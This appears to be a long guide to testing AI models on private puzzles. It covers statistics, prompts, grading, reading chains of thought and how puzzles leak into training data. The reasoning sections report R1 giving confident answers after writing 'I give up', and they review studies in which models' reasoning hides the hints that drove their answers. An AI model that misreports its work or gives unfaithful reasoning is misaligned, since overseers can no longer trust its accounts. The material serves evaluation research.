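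A pass rate from ten runs is only an estimate of how often the model would pass over a very large number of runs. A 95% confidence interval gives a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate about 95% of the time. The usual formula, where p is the observed pass rate and n is the number of runs, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This breaks down in small tests. If a model passes all ten runs, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if ten passes proved that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on 80,000 simulated tests in which they knew the true rate. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

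[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 7/10, this gives 0.645 ± 0.248, or about 40% to 89%.

| Result | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0/10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 7/10 | 42% to 98% | 40% to 89% |
| 9/10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| 10/10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

Ten runs can't establish Wunderlich's claim that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that scored 0/10. A model that passes 10% of the time would still score 0/10 in about 35% of such tests. A model that passes 93% of the time would score 10/10 in about half of them. It would take 35 passes in a row to put the lower bound of the Wilson interval above 90%.

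Fisher's exact test can check whether the difference between two models' scores could be due to chance. Suppose one scores 7/10 and the other 10/10, giving three failures in 20 runs. If the models are equally good, the first failure is equally likely to come from either. The chance that the second comes from the same model is then 9/19, and the chance that the third does too is 8/18. Multiplying these gives a p-value of about 0.21. Equally good models would produce a split this uneven about one time in five, so ten runs are not enough to distinguish GPT-5 from the models with perfect scores.

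If one model scores 10/10, the other has to score 5/10 or lower for the p-value to fall below the conventional 0.05. With 20 runs each, scores of 20/20 and 14/20 give a p-value of about 0.02. Ten runs are therefore enough to detect a large difference, such as the one between the two versions of Grok 4.1, but a tester who sees a smaller difference should do more runs before believing it.

### Why more runs do not replace more puzzles

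These intervals apply only to the puzzle that the tester ran. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. A different set of questions might have been easier or harder for that model. Repeating a puzzle reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

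If a tester runs n puzzles k times each, the variance of the average pass rate, as an estimate of how the model does on puzzles of that kind, is

(D + P/k)/n

where D is the variance in pass rates between puzzles and P is the average variance between runs of the same puzzle. With one puzzle, n is 1, and D stays the same however large k becomes.

In a made-up example, a model passes half of all errand puzzles 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, so its overall pass rate is 60%. D is 0.09 and P is 0.15. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, is then:

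| Design | Total runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One puzzle, 10 runs | 10 | 32 points |
| One puzzle, 100 runs | 100 | 30 points |
| Ten puzzles, 10 runs each | 100 | 10 points |
| 100 puzzles, 1 run each | 100 | 5 points |

Dividing ninety extra runs among nine new puzzles cuts the error by two thirds, while using them all on the original puzzle barely reduces it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise describes adding questions as the simplest way to reduce the variance.

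Results from the car wash question show the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 10/10 in Opper's test, but on SaliTrap, Wu and colleagues' deliberately difficult benchmark, it rejected only 27.2% of the requests in which a tool lacked something the job required. GPT-OSS-120B is a better example. It got Li and colleagues' car wash question right but came last of the 14 models in their 500-prompt test, scoring 70.6% on prompts with a hidden condition and 31.7% on the presence family.

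Wang points out that data noise does not matter to someone who only cares about particular questions, such as those on a driving theory test whose questions are public. It also does not matter to someone who wants a model to do one specific job, but it matters a great deal to a tester who wants to say that one model reasons better than another.

When there are several puzzles, the average pass rate is a better summary than the share of puzzles that a model gets right every time, because the second measure mixes how often a model is right with how consistent it is. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Scout had similar average pass rates, 78.3% and 80.8%, but Qwen got only 47.9% of the puzzles right in all ten runs, while Llama got 66.9%.

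### Instructions around the puzzle

The instructions that come with a puzzle may also affect how well a model does. In February 2026, Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car wash question, using a distance of 100 metres and six sets of instructions, with 20 runs of each. One component used in the instructions was STAR, a method for answering interview questions, which made the model write out the situation, task, action and result in order.

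| Instructions | Passes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role of expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and user profile | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and user profile | 19 |
| All of these plus further background | 20 |

The profile included the fact that the car was in the driveway, but the model still usually recommended walking and passed only 6 times. STAR helped much more, with 17 passes (Fisher's test, p = 0.001). The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those passes, but in terms of the person in the three failures.

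Jo also credits the profile with a further ten percentage points and the background details with five, and says that both are necessary for perfect reliability. There are too few runs to support these claims. The first gain is only two runs (from 17 to 19) and the second is only one (from 19 to 20). Even the difference between 17 and 20 has a p-value of about 0.23.

The follow-up in March, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short prompt containing the role and STAR, the model passed all 20 runs and then all of another 100. The system prompt of InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product, contained the same STAR instructions among more than 60 lines about style, length and the use of numbers. With that prompt, the model passed 0 out of 20 runs given one candidate's profile and 6 out of 20 given another's.

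The paper attributes the long prompt's poor results to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may push the model to answer before reasoning. The reply that began with "Short answer: Walk" fits this explanation. But the study did not test the long prompt without those instructions, so its length, the role of job candidate or another rule could be responsible. The study also had no runs without a system prompt, so the 100% score does not show how much STAR helped Sonnet 4.6, which might have done well without it.

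The large drop is still a warning for anyone who compares a chat app with direct access to a model. A chat app adds its own system prompt, which users usually can't see, and may add memory and tools. OpenAI offered developers a separate version of GPT-5.2 meant to behave more like ChatGPT. If a model gets 10/10 by direct access and a rival gets 5/10 in its app, the difference could come entirely from the app.

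A tester should therefore compare apps with apps, or direct access with direct access. Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use should test the app, because that is what they will use. Direct access with an empty system prompt is better for comparing the models themselves. Even with direct access, it is easy to give models different instructions by mistake. In Li and colleagues' 500-prompt test, one of the 14 models, Qwen3.5-27B, received the instruction "Answer concisely" and the others received none. Li and colleagues used an empty system prompt for every model in their later, stricter test.

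### Marking the answers

With one puzzle and ten short replies, the safest way to score the replies is to read them. Jo's first automatic scorer looked for the words "walk" and "drive" and treated any reply containing both as ambiguous. Nearly every explanation mentions both options, so the scorer reported a pass rate of 0% for every set of instructions. Its replacement searched for phrases such as "should drive". Jo had to remove bold formatting first because the asterisks around a word broke the match.

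A language model can grade more varied replies, but it also makes mistakes. The model that graded Li and colleagues' 500-prompt test agreed with human annotators on 89.7% of a sample of 300 responses. At that rate, human annotators would disagree with about one mark in a ten-run test, which could turn a 10/10 into a 9/10.

Asking for the answer in a fixed format makes marking easier. In their stricter test, Li and colleagues required the first line to give the choice as A or B, and at least 99.3% of each model's replies complied. But with this format, a model that doesn't write a chain of thought beforehand has to give its answer before it has worked anything out, so it's safer to ask for the choice on the last line. Every model should get the same format instruction, because it is part of the prompt.

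## Reading the reasoning: length, giving up and reliability

If two models solve a puzzle equally often, one may write only a few lines while the other writes pages, revises its conclusions and sometimes reaches its output limit before finishing. A tester who can read the chain of thought can also see whether the model checked its work and whether its final answer follows from what it wrote.

### What a tester can see

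Open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 show the whole chain of thought. A tester can measure its length, count how often it reverses a conclusion, and compare its last lines with the final answer. But the text may leave out what determined the answer.

Many closed models show only a summary of their reasoning. The summary usually gives a fair idea of the approach the model took, but its length is a poor guide to the length of the original. The model may also have checked its work even if the summary doesn't mention it.

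Direct access also gives a token count, because companies charge for hidden reasoning as well as for the visible answer. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, used these counts to detect reasoning that nobody outside the company could read. On two problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, Claude Sonnet showed only a short final answer but was billed at 755 and 1,627 tokens, nearly all of which must have been hidden reasoning.

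Token counts work well for comparing runs of one model but poorly for comparing models from different companies, because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *The Price of Thought* (2026) warns against treating the reported counts as "identical units of cognition". The names of reasoning settings aren't a reliable basis for comparison either. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), the average number of reasoning tokens differed about a hundredfold between companies' models, even though each was on its lightest reasoning setting. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to ten times as many on simple knowledge questions.

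Elapsed time, such as the nearly eight minutes that impressed Piper, is the weakest evidence. It depends on how busy the servers are and how fast the model writes, as well as on how much it writes.

### The Sunday Puzzle study

The most detailed study of how models reason through puzzles like these is *PhD Knowledge Not Required* (2025), by Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues. It uses puzzles from a radio quiz. Every week, the American broadcaster NPR sets its listeners a word puzzle and gives them until Thursday to solve it. One puzzle asked for a seven-letter food that becomes two words with the same meaning when its first letter moves to fifth place. The answer is "brisket", which becomes "risk" and "bet". The team collected 594 of these puzzles from thirteen years of transcripts, added missing dates and places, and removed puzzles with many valid answers.

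The puzzles suit this purpose because they are hard to solve but easy to check, and they need only general knowledge (mostly American). The researchers gave each model each puzzle with no other instructions. They counted a reply as correct if it contained every phrase in the official answer, so a reply that mentioned the right answer among several others could also pass.

| Model | Puzzles solved |
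|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 61% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, extended thinking | 45% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36% |
| GPT-4.5 (no reasoning) | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (no reasoning) | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning) | 11% |

o1, o3-mini and R1 were about level on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, so the radio puzzles revealed a gap that the expert questions had missed. The researchers put it down to o1's better general knowledge. Reasoning also helped a great deal. R1, which DeepSeek built from DeepSeek-V3, scored 36% against V3's 11%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a single model with two modes, and it went from 18% to 45% when the researchers turned its extended thinking on. Developers had trained these models to reason mainly on mathematics and code, so the skill had carried over to wordplay.

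**Giving up.** R1 wrote "I give up" on 142 puzzles, and Claude did so on 18. R1 then gave an answer anyway. The solution to one puzzle was a five-letter word that gains a syllable when its middle letter moves back one place in the alphabet. R1 answered "penne" and "penné", neither of which had come up in its reasoning, and explained that changing the "n" to an "m" turned one into the other. On another puzzle, whose answer was "daiquiri", R1 needed an eight-letter word with three syllables and settled on "queueing", which it had already called "a stretch". R1 presented its final answers confidently, so someone who saw only those would not have known that it had not found a solution.

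On 50 puzzles, R1 sometimes reached the limit of 32,768 tokens before it finished reasoning. The brisket puzzle was one of the two worst, with five unfinished runs out of ten. When the researchers raised the limit to about 128,000 tokens for those two puzzles, two runs in ten still didn't finish.

In an extreme case, R1 proposed and withdrew answers 58 times in a single response. The puzzle asked for a famous American whose name has eight letters, including one consonant four times and no other consonant. R1 tried Jesse Jackson, Woodrow Wilson and Eliot Ness, and rejected each because the name was too long. The researchers estimate that R1 retracted answers in this way in 29 responses, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in 18 and o1-mini in three. In ten other responses, R1 found the right answer, considered wrong ones and then returned to the right one. On a puzzle about a category with seven members,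 it found "continents" and then wrote three times as much as it had written up to that point before giving that answer.

Gemini's accuracy levelled off at about 10,000 tokens of reasoning. R1's kept rising a little longer but levelled off well before 20,000. Beyond a certain length, both models stopped coming up with new candidate answers and repeated old ones.

R1 could often recognise answers it could not find. The researchers took 69 puzzles that o1 had solved but R1 never had, and asked R1 to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. It chose correctly on 66. Its trouble was mostly with searching, which also explains why extra attempts helped. In ten tries per puzzle, R1 found the answer at least once on 62% of the puzzles, about the same as o1's 61%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because o1's is its average accuracy, while R1's counts a puzzle as solved if any of the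 ten answers matched the answer key.

All these scores date from early 2025, and the models are now several generations old. Comparing a model with and without reasoning has also become harder. In July 2026, Moon found that Claude Fable 5 rejects a request to turn its reasoning off. Some runs still end without an answer. In Moon's preliminary tests of Claude Sonnet at high effort on a competition problem, some runs used up the whole token allowance without answering, and others gave a quick wrong answer.

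### Why long reasoning often goes with wrong answers

Hard puzzles take more steps, and models get them wrong more often. A tester who pools runs from several puzzles will therefore tend to find that the wrong answers are longer, even if the extra length does no harm. So R1's 58 retractions are not enough to conclude that a model that writes a lot is confused.

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, avoided this problem by having four open-weight models answer each question 20 times and comparing the shortest run with the longest. On 90 competition mathematics problems, the shortest runs were right more often than the longest for every model. The gap was widest for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 49B, whose shortest runs were right 63.4% of the time and longest runs 28.9%. For the full-size R1, the figures were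 83.3% and 58.9%. But on the GPQA science questions, R1's shortest runs were right slightly less often than randomly chosen ones, at 75.8% against 76.2%.

The same researchers split the mathematics problems by difficulty. These are the average lengths for R1-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's output:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 4,900 tokens | 13,700 tokens |
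| Hard problems | 14,400 tokens | 15,800 tokens |

Right answers to hard problems took more tokens than wrong answers to easy ones. A run of 14,000 tokens would be a warning sign on an easy problem but normal on a hard one, so a run's length is useful only when compared with other runs of the same puzzle.

Wrong runs also contained more backtracking. R1-32B used words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" an average of 352 times in wrong mathematics answers and 95 times in right ones. Long runs have more room for such words, but in most cases the difference remained when Hassid and colleagues compared runs of similar length. The exception was the full-size R1 on mathematics. Word counts are a crude measure of backtracking, since "but" can introduce a useful check or a pointless one. With ten runs of a private puzzle, the tester can read each check and see whether it found a mistake.

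### Too much reasoning and too little

Even within one puzzle, a long wrong run does not prove that the length caused the wrong answer. The model may have made a mistake early and kept writing because it could not find an answer that fitted. To test whether length causes errors, researchers have to set the amount of reasoning themselves.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, did this with very easy questions. They told a model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. They tested each model in two ways. In one, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they let the model answer normally five times and sorted the answers by length.

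Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% with a lot. This happened in both tests, which is good evidence that the extra reasoning itself lowered its accuracy. R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% on its shortest runs to 30% on its longest, but it didn't fall this way when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, so R1's longer reasoning may have been a result of confusion. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less, though it also wrote less. On standard arithmetic tests without these distractors, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

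The key puzzle also contains a distraction, the locksmith's closing time. If a model fails the puzzle at high effort, the tester should try a lower effort setting before concluding that the model can't solve it.

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's reasoning is surplus. They took finished chains of thought from six open-weight models, cut each one at many points, and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after accuracy first reached its peak, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 percentage points below that peak.

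These figures exaggerate the problem because the researchers could identify the peak only afterwards. An average chain, about 8,300 tokens long, had roughly 32 cuts. Suppose a model were right half the time at every cut. With 16 answers at each, chance alone would make its best cut look about 75% accurate, and its accuracy would appear to fall 25 points by the end. So some of the nine-point drop, and some of the apparent surplus, must be due to chance.

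Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, also report that long reasoning makes models abandon right answers, but two of their results can't both be correct. They tested a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 on 60 competition problems. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, they count 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, a net loss of 55 right answers. Yet they report that accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points over the same range, or about half a problem.

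Models can also stop too early. One of the Sunday puzzles asked for a famous person with a three-part name, where the first and last letters of each part spell a European city and lake. The answer is Lulu Garcia-Navarro, which gives Lugano. R1 kept coming back to Lugano, but it decided that a matching name was "not likely" to exist and never searched properly for one. A tester who read only the final answer would not know that R1 had found the right city.

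For many questions, whether the model reasons at all matters most. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that turning reasoning on raised multiple-choice scores by 12.74 percentage points for a GPT model and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the reasoning allowance after that from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added between 0.48 and 2.10 points across four model families.

### Effort, accuracy and cost on pencil puzzles

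Puzzles that need long chains of deduction are a different matter. Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, tested 51 models in March 2026 on 300 logic puzzles of 20 types, including sudoku. A solving program had confirmed that every puzzle had exactly one solution. These are GPT-5.2's results when it had to give the whole solution in one reply:

| Reasoning effort | Puzzles solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
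| None | 1 | 0.3% |
| Low | 7 | 2.3% |
| Medium | 28 | 9.3% |
| High | 62 | 20.7% |
| Extra high | 81 | 27.0% |

Waugh calls this an 81-fold improvement, but that figure depends on the single puzzle the model solved without reasoning. If it had solved two, the improvement would have been about 40-fold. The steady rise from 7 puzzles to 62 is better evidence. Each model tried each puzzle once, so the step from high to extra high is less certain.

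At extra-high effort, 35% of the requests failed without returning an answer. They all failed between one and four hours in, which suggests that the server was cutting off long runs. The score of 27.0% counts them as failures. Leaving them out would raise it to about 42%, but the requests that timed out may well have been the hardest puzzles. For a private puzzle, the tester should report unfinished runs separately and say whether the pass rate includes them, because they matter to anyone who needs an answer, even if a reader interested in the model's ability may want to allow more time.

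Waugh also let models make moves one at a time and check the board for broken rules. On the same 84 puzzles, this raised GPT-5.2's score at extra-high effort from 20.2% to 56.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking went from 0% to 30% on 30 puzzles, so a reliable outside check can make up for a lot of missing reasoning. Attempts were expensive, averaging $9.74 for GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort and $10.89 for Claude.

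In this version of the test, Claude Opus 4.6 solved seven of 30 puzzles (23.3%) at maximum effort and nine (30.0%) at its default setting. Waugh takes this as a sign that more effort does not always help, but a difference of two puzzles could easily be chance.

*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found a clearer limit to the benefit of extra effort on practical tasks. The success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort, but the maximum setting brought no further measurable gain. Between low and high effort, 69% of the extra tokens went to tasks whose outcome did not change.

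### Comparing two models with the same pass rate

Suppose two models each get ten runs of the key puzzle and both answer "tomorrow" eight times. All the numbers in this table are made up:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Median length | 450 tokens | 900 tokens |
| Shortest and longest run | 380 and 510 | 300 and 7,230 |
| Lengths of the two wrong runs | 410 and 490 | 5,200 and 7,230 |
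| Total tokens | 4,480 | 20,000 |
| Tokens per correct answer | 560 | 2,500 |

The median is the middle value, so one huge run does not distort it. It also still works if a run or two hit the token limit, even though the tester knows only that those runs would have been longer. Here the tester can say that B typically writes about twice as much as A on this puzzle. That doesn't show that B thinks harder or that the puzzle is harder for B, especially if the models come from different companies.

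The spread shows that B is much less predictable. Its shortest run was shorter than any of A's, and its longest was 24 times as long as its shortest. A tester who ran B only once could have concluded that it was either very quick or very slow.

Tokens per correct answer is the total number of tokens used, including those from wrong and unfinished runs, divided by the number of correct answers. By this measure, B used about 4.5 times as many tokens as A, but two runs account for 62% of B's total, so another ten runs might give a very different figure. Multiplying each run's tokens by the model's price per token gives the costs to compare.

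Moon calculated costs in this way for 30 competition problems in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at about 22 cents per correct answer, and GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at about 2.5 cents. Moon also ran Claude Sonnet 5 five times per problem to compare requesting high effort explicitly with leaving the setting out. High is the documented default, so the two should have been equivalent, but requesting it explicitly cost about 15% more per call, with no detectable difference in accuracy. Testers should therefore record whether they set the effort level or used the default.

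B's two wrong runs were also its longest. If length were unrelated to correctness, this would happen one time in 45. That is enough to make the tester suspicious of B's long answers to this puzzle, but a tester who noticed the pattern only after looking at the data should check it on new runs. None of these differences would justify saying that A reasons better than B.

### Whether the reasoning shows how the model got its answer

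A tester who reads R1's reasoning can see that its answer, "penne", did not follow from it. When an answer does follow, it is harder to tell whether the model used the reasoning to reach it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) suggests testing this by changing the text of the chain of thought, which should change the answer if the model uses that text. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may be a justification for an answer that the model would have given anyway.

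Some experiments have found that a model's reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers slipped a hint into the question. Models often gave the answer the hint suggested without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. The review also notes that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right.

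In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied R1 and GPT-OSS-120B by training a small program, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity as it reasoned. They also had another language model read the chain of thought and judge when it contained an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer long before it was clear from the text. In 215 of 522 R1 responses to these questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. In one, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the meaning of "New World Order" and went through all four options three times, although the probe's prediction never changed.

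On the harder GPQA questions, however, the probe and the reader became more accurate at about the same rate for R1, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. The difference between easier and harder questions was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B. Changes of mind were also more than twice as common per step in R1's responses where the probe's predictions were less certain. So a "wait" in the text is some evidence of real uncertainty, although the researchers found no reliable link between when a model wrote it and when its prediction shifted.

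Many private puzzles are closer to the easy questions. The key puzzle takes one or two steps, and a model may have settled on "tomorrow" before writing about the sister. Its explanation could still be correct, but a long, careful explanation is weak evidence that the model needed to work through those steps to reach the answer. A right answer can also come with an absurd explanation, like Sonar's argument about the energy needed to produce food.

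*Position* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change the fact that the model called decisive and see whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies. The control version does this by swapping the sister's key for her car, provided the model gave the missing key as its reason to wait. If the model switches to "now", its behaviour fits that reason, though it may have responded to the changed fact without relying on the written reasoning.

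## How a puzzle leaks and what secrecy can protect

All these ways of comparing models depend on the puzzle being absent from each model's training data. But typing a puzzle into a chatbot gives the company that runs it a copy, which could end up in the training data for its next model. Other people can also leak a puzzle by posting it or similar ones online.

### Public posts and the SWE-bench Verified case

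The best evidence that public test material reaches models comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI picked from an older benchmark in 2024. In each problem, a model gets a bug report from an open-source Python project and has to fix the code. The reports and the programmers' own fixes, which were the answers, were already public on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

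OpenAI first saw signs of trouble when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not specify. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 wrote that the software had probably gained this setting around version 4.1 or 4.2, information that could have come only from its training.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 could see the official fix and had 15 turns to draw out details the other model had memorized. Another model rated how much each one reproduced, and a further check on the worst cases confirmed that GPT-5 had not given the details away. All three models could reproduce parts of some problems or fixes. Gemini reproduced details of the description and the exact code change from a problem's ID alone, and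 Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

The published example for GPT-5.2 is less convincing, because the prompt contained most of the one-sentence description and a good programmer might have guessed the fix from it. OpenAI doesn't say how many problems each model recognised. The models may also have learned the fixes from the original projects rather than from copies of the benchmark, but this matters little to someone protecting a puzzle. Either way, the answers were on the public web, and models from three companies had learned some of them.

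### Chats and feedback

Barrett reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026) that most major chatbots are trained on consumers' conversations by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists the three largest chatbots, as well as Copilot, Grok and Meta AI, among those that collect chats to improve their responses. The table gives the terms for the three largest in the second half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

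| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini app |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company may train on chats | By default on Free, Plus and Pro, unless the user turns it off | If the user allows it in the privacy settings | If the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| Private mode, with no training | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |
| What a rating or other feedback can send for training | The whole conversation, even after opting out | The whole conversation | The last 24 hours of chats, even with Keep Activity off |

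The last row is the easiest to overlook. A tester who sees a wrong answer may click "thumbs down" without thinking, which can share a puzzle that the settings would otherwise have protected. With Gemini, the click can also expose the control version and anything else the tester tried that day.

Anthropic presents its training setting as the user's choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls it opt-out, because Anthropic can use the chats unless the user turns the setting off. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) also extended the time the company keeps chats from 30 days to five years for users who allow training. Deleting a Claude chat keeps it out of future training. Deleting a Gemini chat is less effective if a human reviewer has already seen it, because Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three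 years.

These terms show what the companies may do, but nobody seems to have documented a case in which a private puzzle reached a model through a tester's chats, so this route remains a reasonable suspicion. The risk also depends on the rest of the conversation. A wrong answer doesn't give away the solution, but many people go on to correct the model. Jo's follow-up question about the car wash, for example, would give a later model both the puzzle and the catch. It is safer for the tester to close the conversation without comment, whatever the answer was.

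### Requests sent by direct access

Direct access comes with stricter terms. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent this way unless the customer opts in, though it normally keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic also does not train on data from its commercial products by default. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, it deletes requests and replies within 30 days, but keeps them for up to two years if its safety systems flag them as breaking the rules.

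Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google does not use paid requests to improve its products, but it can use free ones, and human reviewers may read them. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, the terms for paid requests also cover free ones. A later version of the terms extends this protection to all use by anyone who has activated a billing account. A tester outside those regions who uses the free allowance to save a few pence may therefore have the puzzle read by reviewers or used to improve Google's products.

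People who write tests may be tempted to opt in to data sharing. OpenAI invites customers to share evaluation data as well as ordinary requests, and says that this will help with "future evaluation and training of models". Anyone keeping a puzzle private should check that data sharing is off.

Some testers suspect that companies search their logs for benchmark questions. There is no public evidence of this, and training on questions found this way would break the terms above, but a tester can't rule it out. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that direct access requires the tester to send the full question every time, so each run is another chance for someone to store it. A gateway such as Opper adds another company that handles the text.

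Large customers can ask a provider to keep none of their data. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, requires such an agreement from every company whose models it tests. These agreements have become harder to get. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept requests to its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, for 30 days, even for customers who had an agreement to keep nothing (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026). It keeps the requests to detect misuse that only shows up across many of them, and says that its staff cannot read them by default.

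Testers can avoid this kind of exposure completely only by running the model on a computer they control. An individual can do this offline with a small open-weight model, but not with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Web search, paid reviewers and sibling puzzles

Web search can reveal an answer during the test, as it did for Google's search AI on the car wash question. It can also leak the puzzle, because a model may include the puzzle's wording in its search query. OpenAI warns that other companies' policies apply to data they receive this way.

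Companies also pay people to correct their models. Google says that reviewers, including some who work for outside contractors, read a portion of Gemini chats, judge whether the answers are poor or inaccurate, and suggest better ones. Google uses these suggestions to improve its models' responses. A good private puzzle often gets a wrong answer, which a reviewer would then correct. Because the correction would include the solution, review is more dangerous to the puzzle than storage of the chat alone. Some puzzle writers suspect that companies also pay experts to hunt for questions that models fail, but Google's notice doesn't confirm this. It describes people reviewing ordinary users' chats.

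A puzzle can also lose its value when people publish similar ones. If hundreds of people post variations on the car wash question, a model trained on those posts might learn to check whether the object has to be there, and would then find the key puzzle easier without having seen it. This is plausible but hard to prove, because a model that had become better at reasoning would show the same improvement.

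Training on a famous puzzle can also make a model worse at variations of it. Kagi, a search-engine company, tests models with an altered version of the riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because "he's my son". In Kagi's version, a nurse tells the surgeon that he is a dog without a medical licence, and then asks why he can't operate. Only 51% of attempts succeed. Kagi attributes the failures to models' tendency to give the classic answer, which they seem to have learned without learning when it applies.

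### How much other testers hide

Epoch AI keeps more of its Mystery Game Puzzles secret than most test makers do. It withholds the name of the game, the prompt, example positions and the models' transcripts. It does publish its method, in which a program plays random games, stops partway through, and keeps positions that have a single best move. But a company whose model is tested through direct access receives the positions with each request, so Epoch AI is relying on the company not to look at them.

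Kagi keeps its list of 116 tasks unpublished and changes it over time, mostly by making it harder. It publishes a few sample questions with their success rates to show the style. Changing the list limits how long a leaked question can distort scores, but it also makes old and new scores hard to compare. Kagi's results table lists o3 at 67.6%, which is impossible on 116 tasks marked right or wrong, since 78 correct answers would give 67.2% and 79 would give 68.1%. But 75 out of 111 gives 67.6%, and the scores for o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini also fit 111 tasks. The table therefore probably mixes results from different versions of the list, and readers can't tell how much this affects the scores without seeing the tasks. Kagi has also sent tasks to some models through other companies, including OpenRouter and Together, so those companies have received tasks that Kagi hasn't published.

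InsanityBench began as ten handmade cryptic puzzles. Its creator published only one, without its solution. That puzzle was easy, and models already solved it more often than the rest, so publishing it gave readers an example and did little harm to the benchmark. A few friends had roughly checked the others.

The puzzles in EnigmaEval were already online when Scale Labs built the benchmark. The researchers took them, along with their solutions, from the archives of puzzle hunts. They removed the names of the sources when they transcribed the puzzles, but this didn't affect the copies on the web. So although Scale Labs kept the full collection of 1,161 puzzles private until it released them in July 2026, a model could have trained on many of them before the benchmark existed. Epoch AI notes that Scale tested most of the models after first releasing the benchmark, and marks their scores with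 a warning about contamination. A "private" puzzle taken from an old book or website has the same problem.

ARC Prize uses several degrees of secrecy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 400 public training tasks in ARC-AGI-2, 120 "semi-private" tasks that have been sent to commercial models and carry "some risk of leakage", and 120 fully private tasks for the final scores in its competition. For the newer ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games, Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* explains that competitors must submit their code to run on ARC Prize's servers. The private games stay on those servers, but the companies with the best-known models don't usually hand their models over.

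### Canary strings, held-out puzzles and hashes

A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that a tester puts in any file containing the puzzle. A developer preparing training data can search for known canaries and remove the documents that contain them. If a model can recite the string, it has almost certainly trained on a document containing it. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for canaries and password-protecting test files posted online.

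A canary string works only if the developer cooperates, and it fails as soon as someone copies the puzzle without it. It also gives no protection in a chat. Pasting it into the prompt would tell the model that this is a test, so it should appear only in the file. A model that can't recite the string may still have seen the puzzle.

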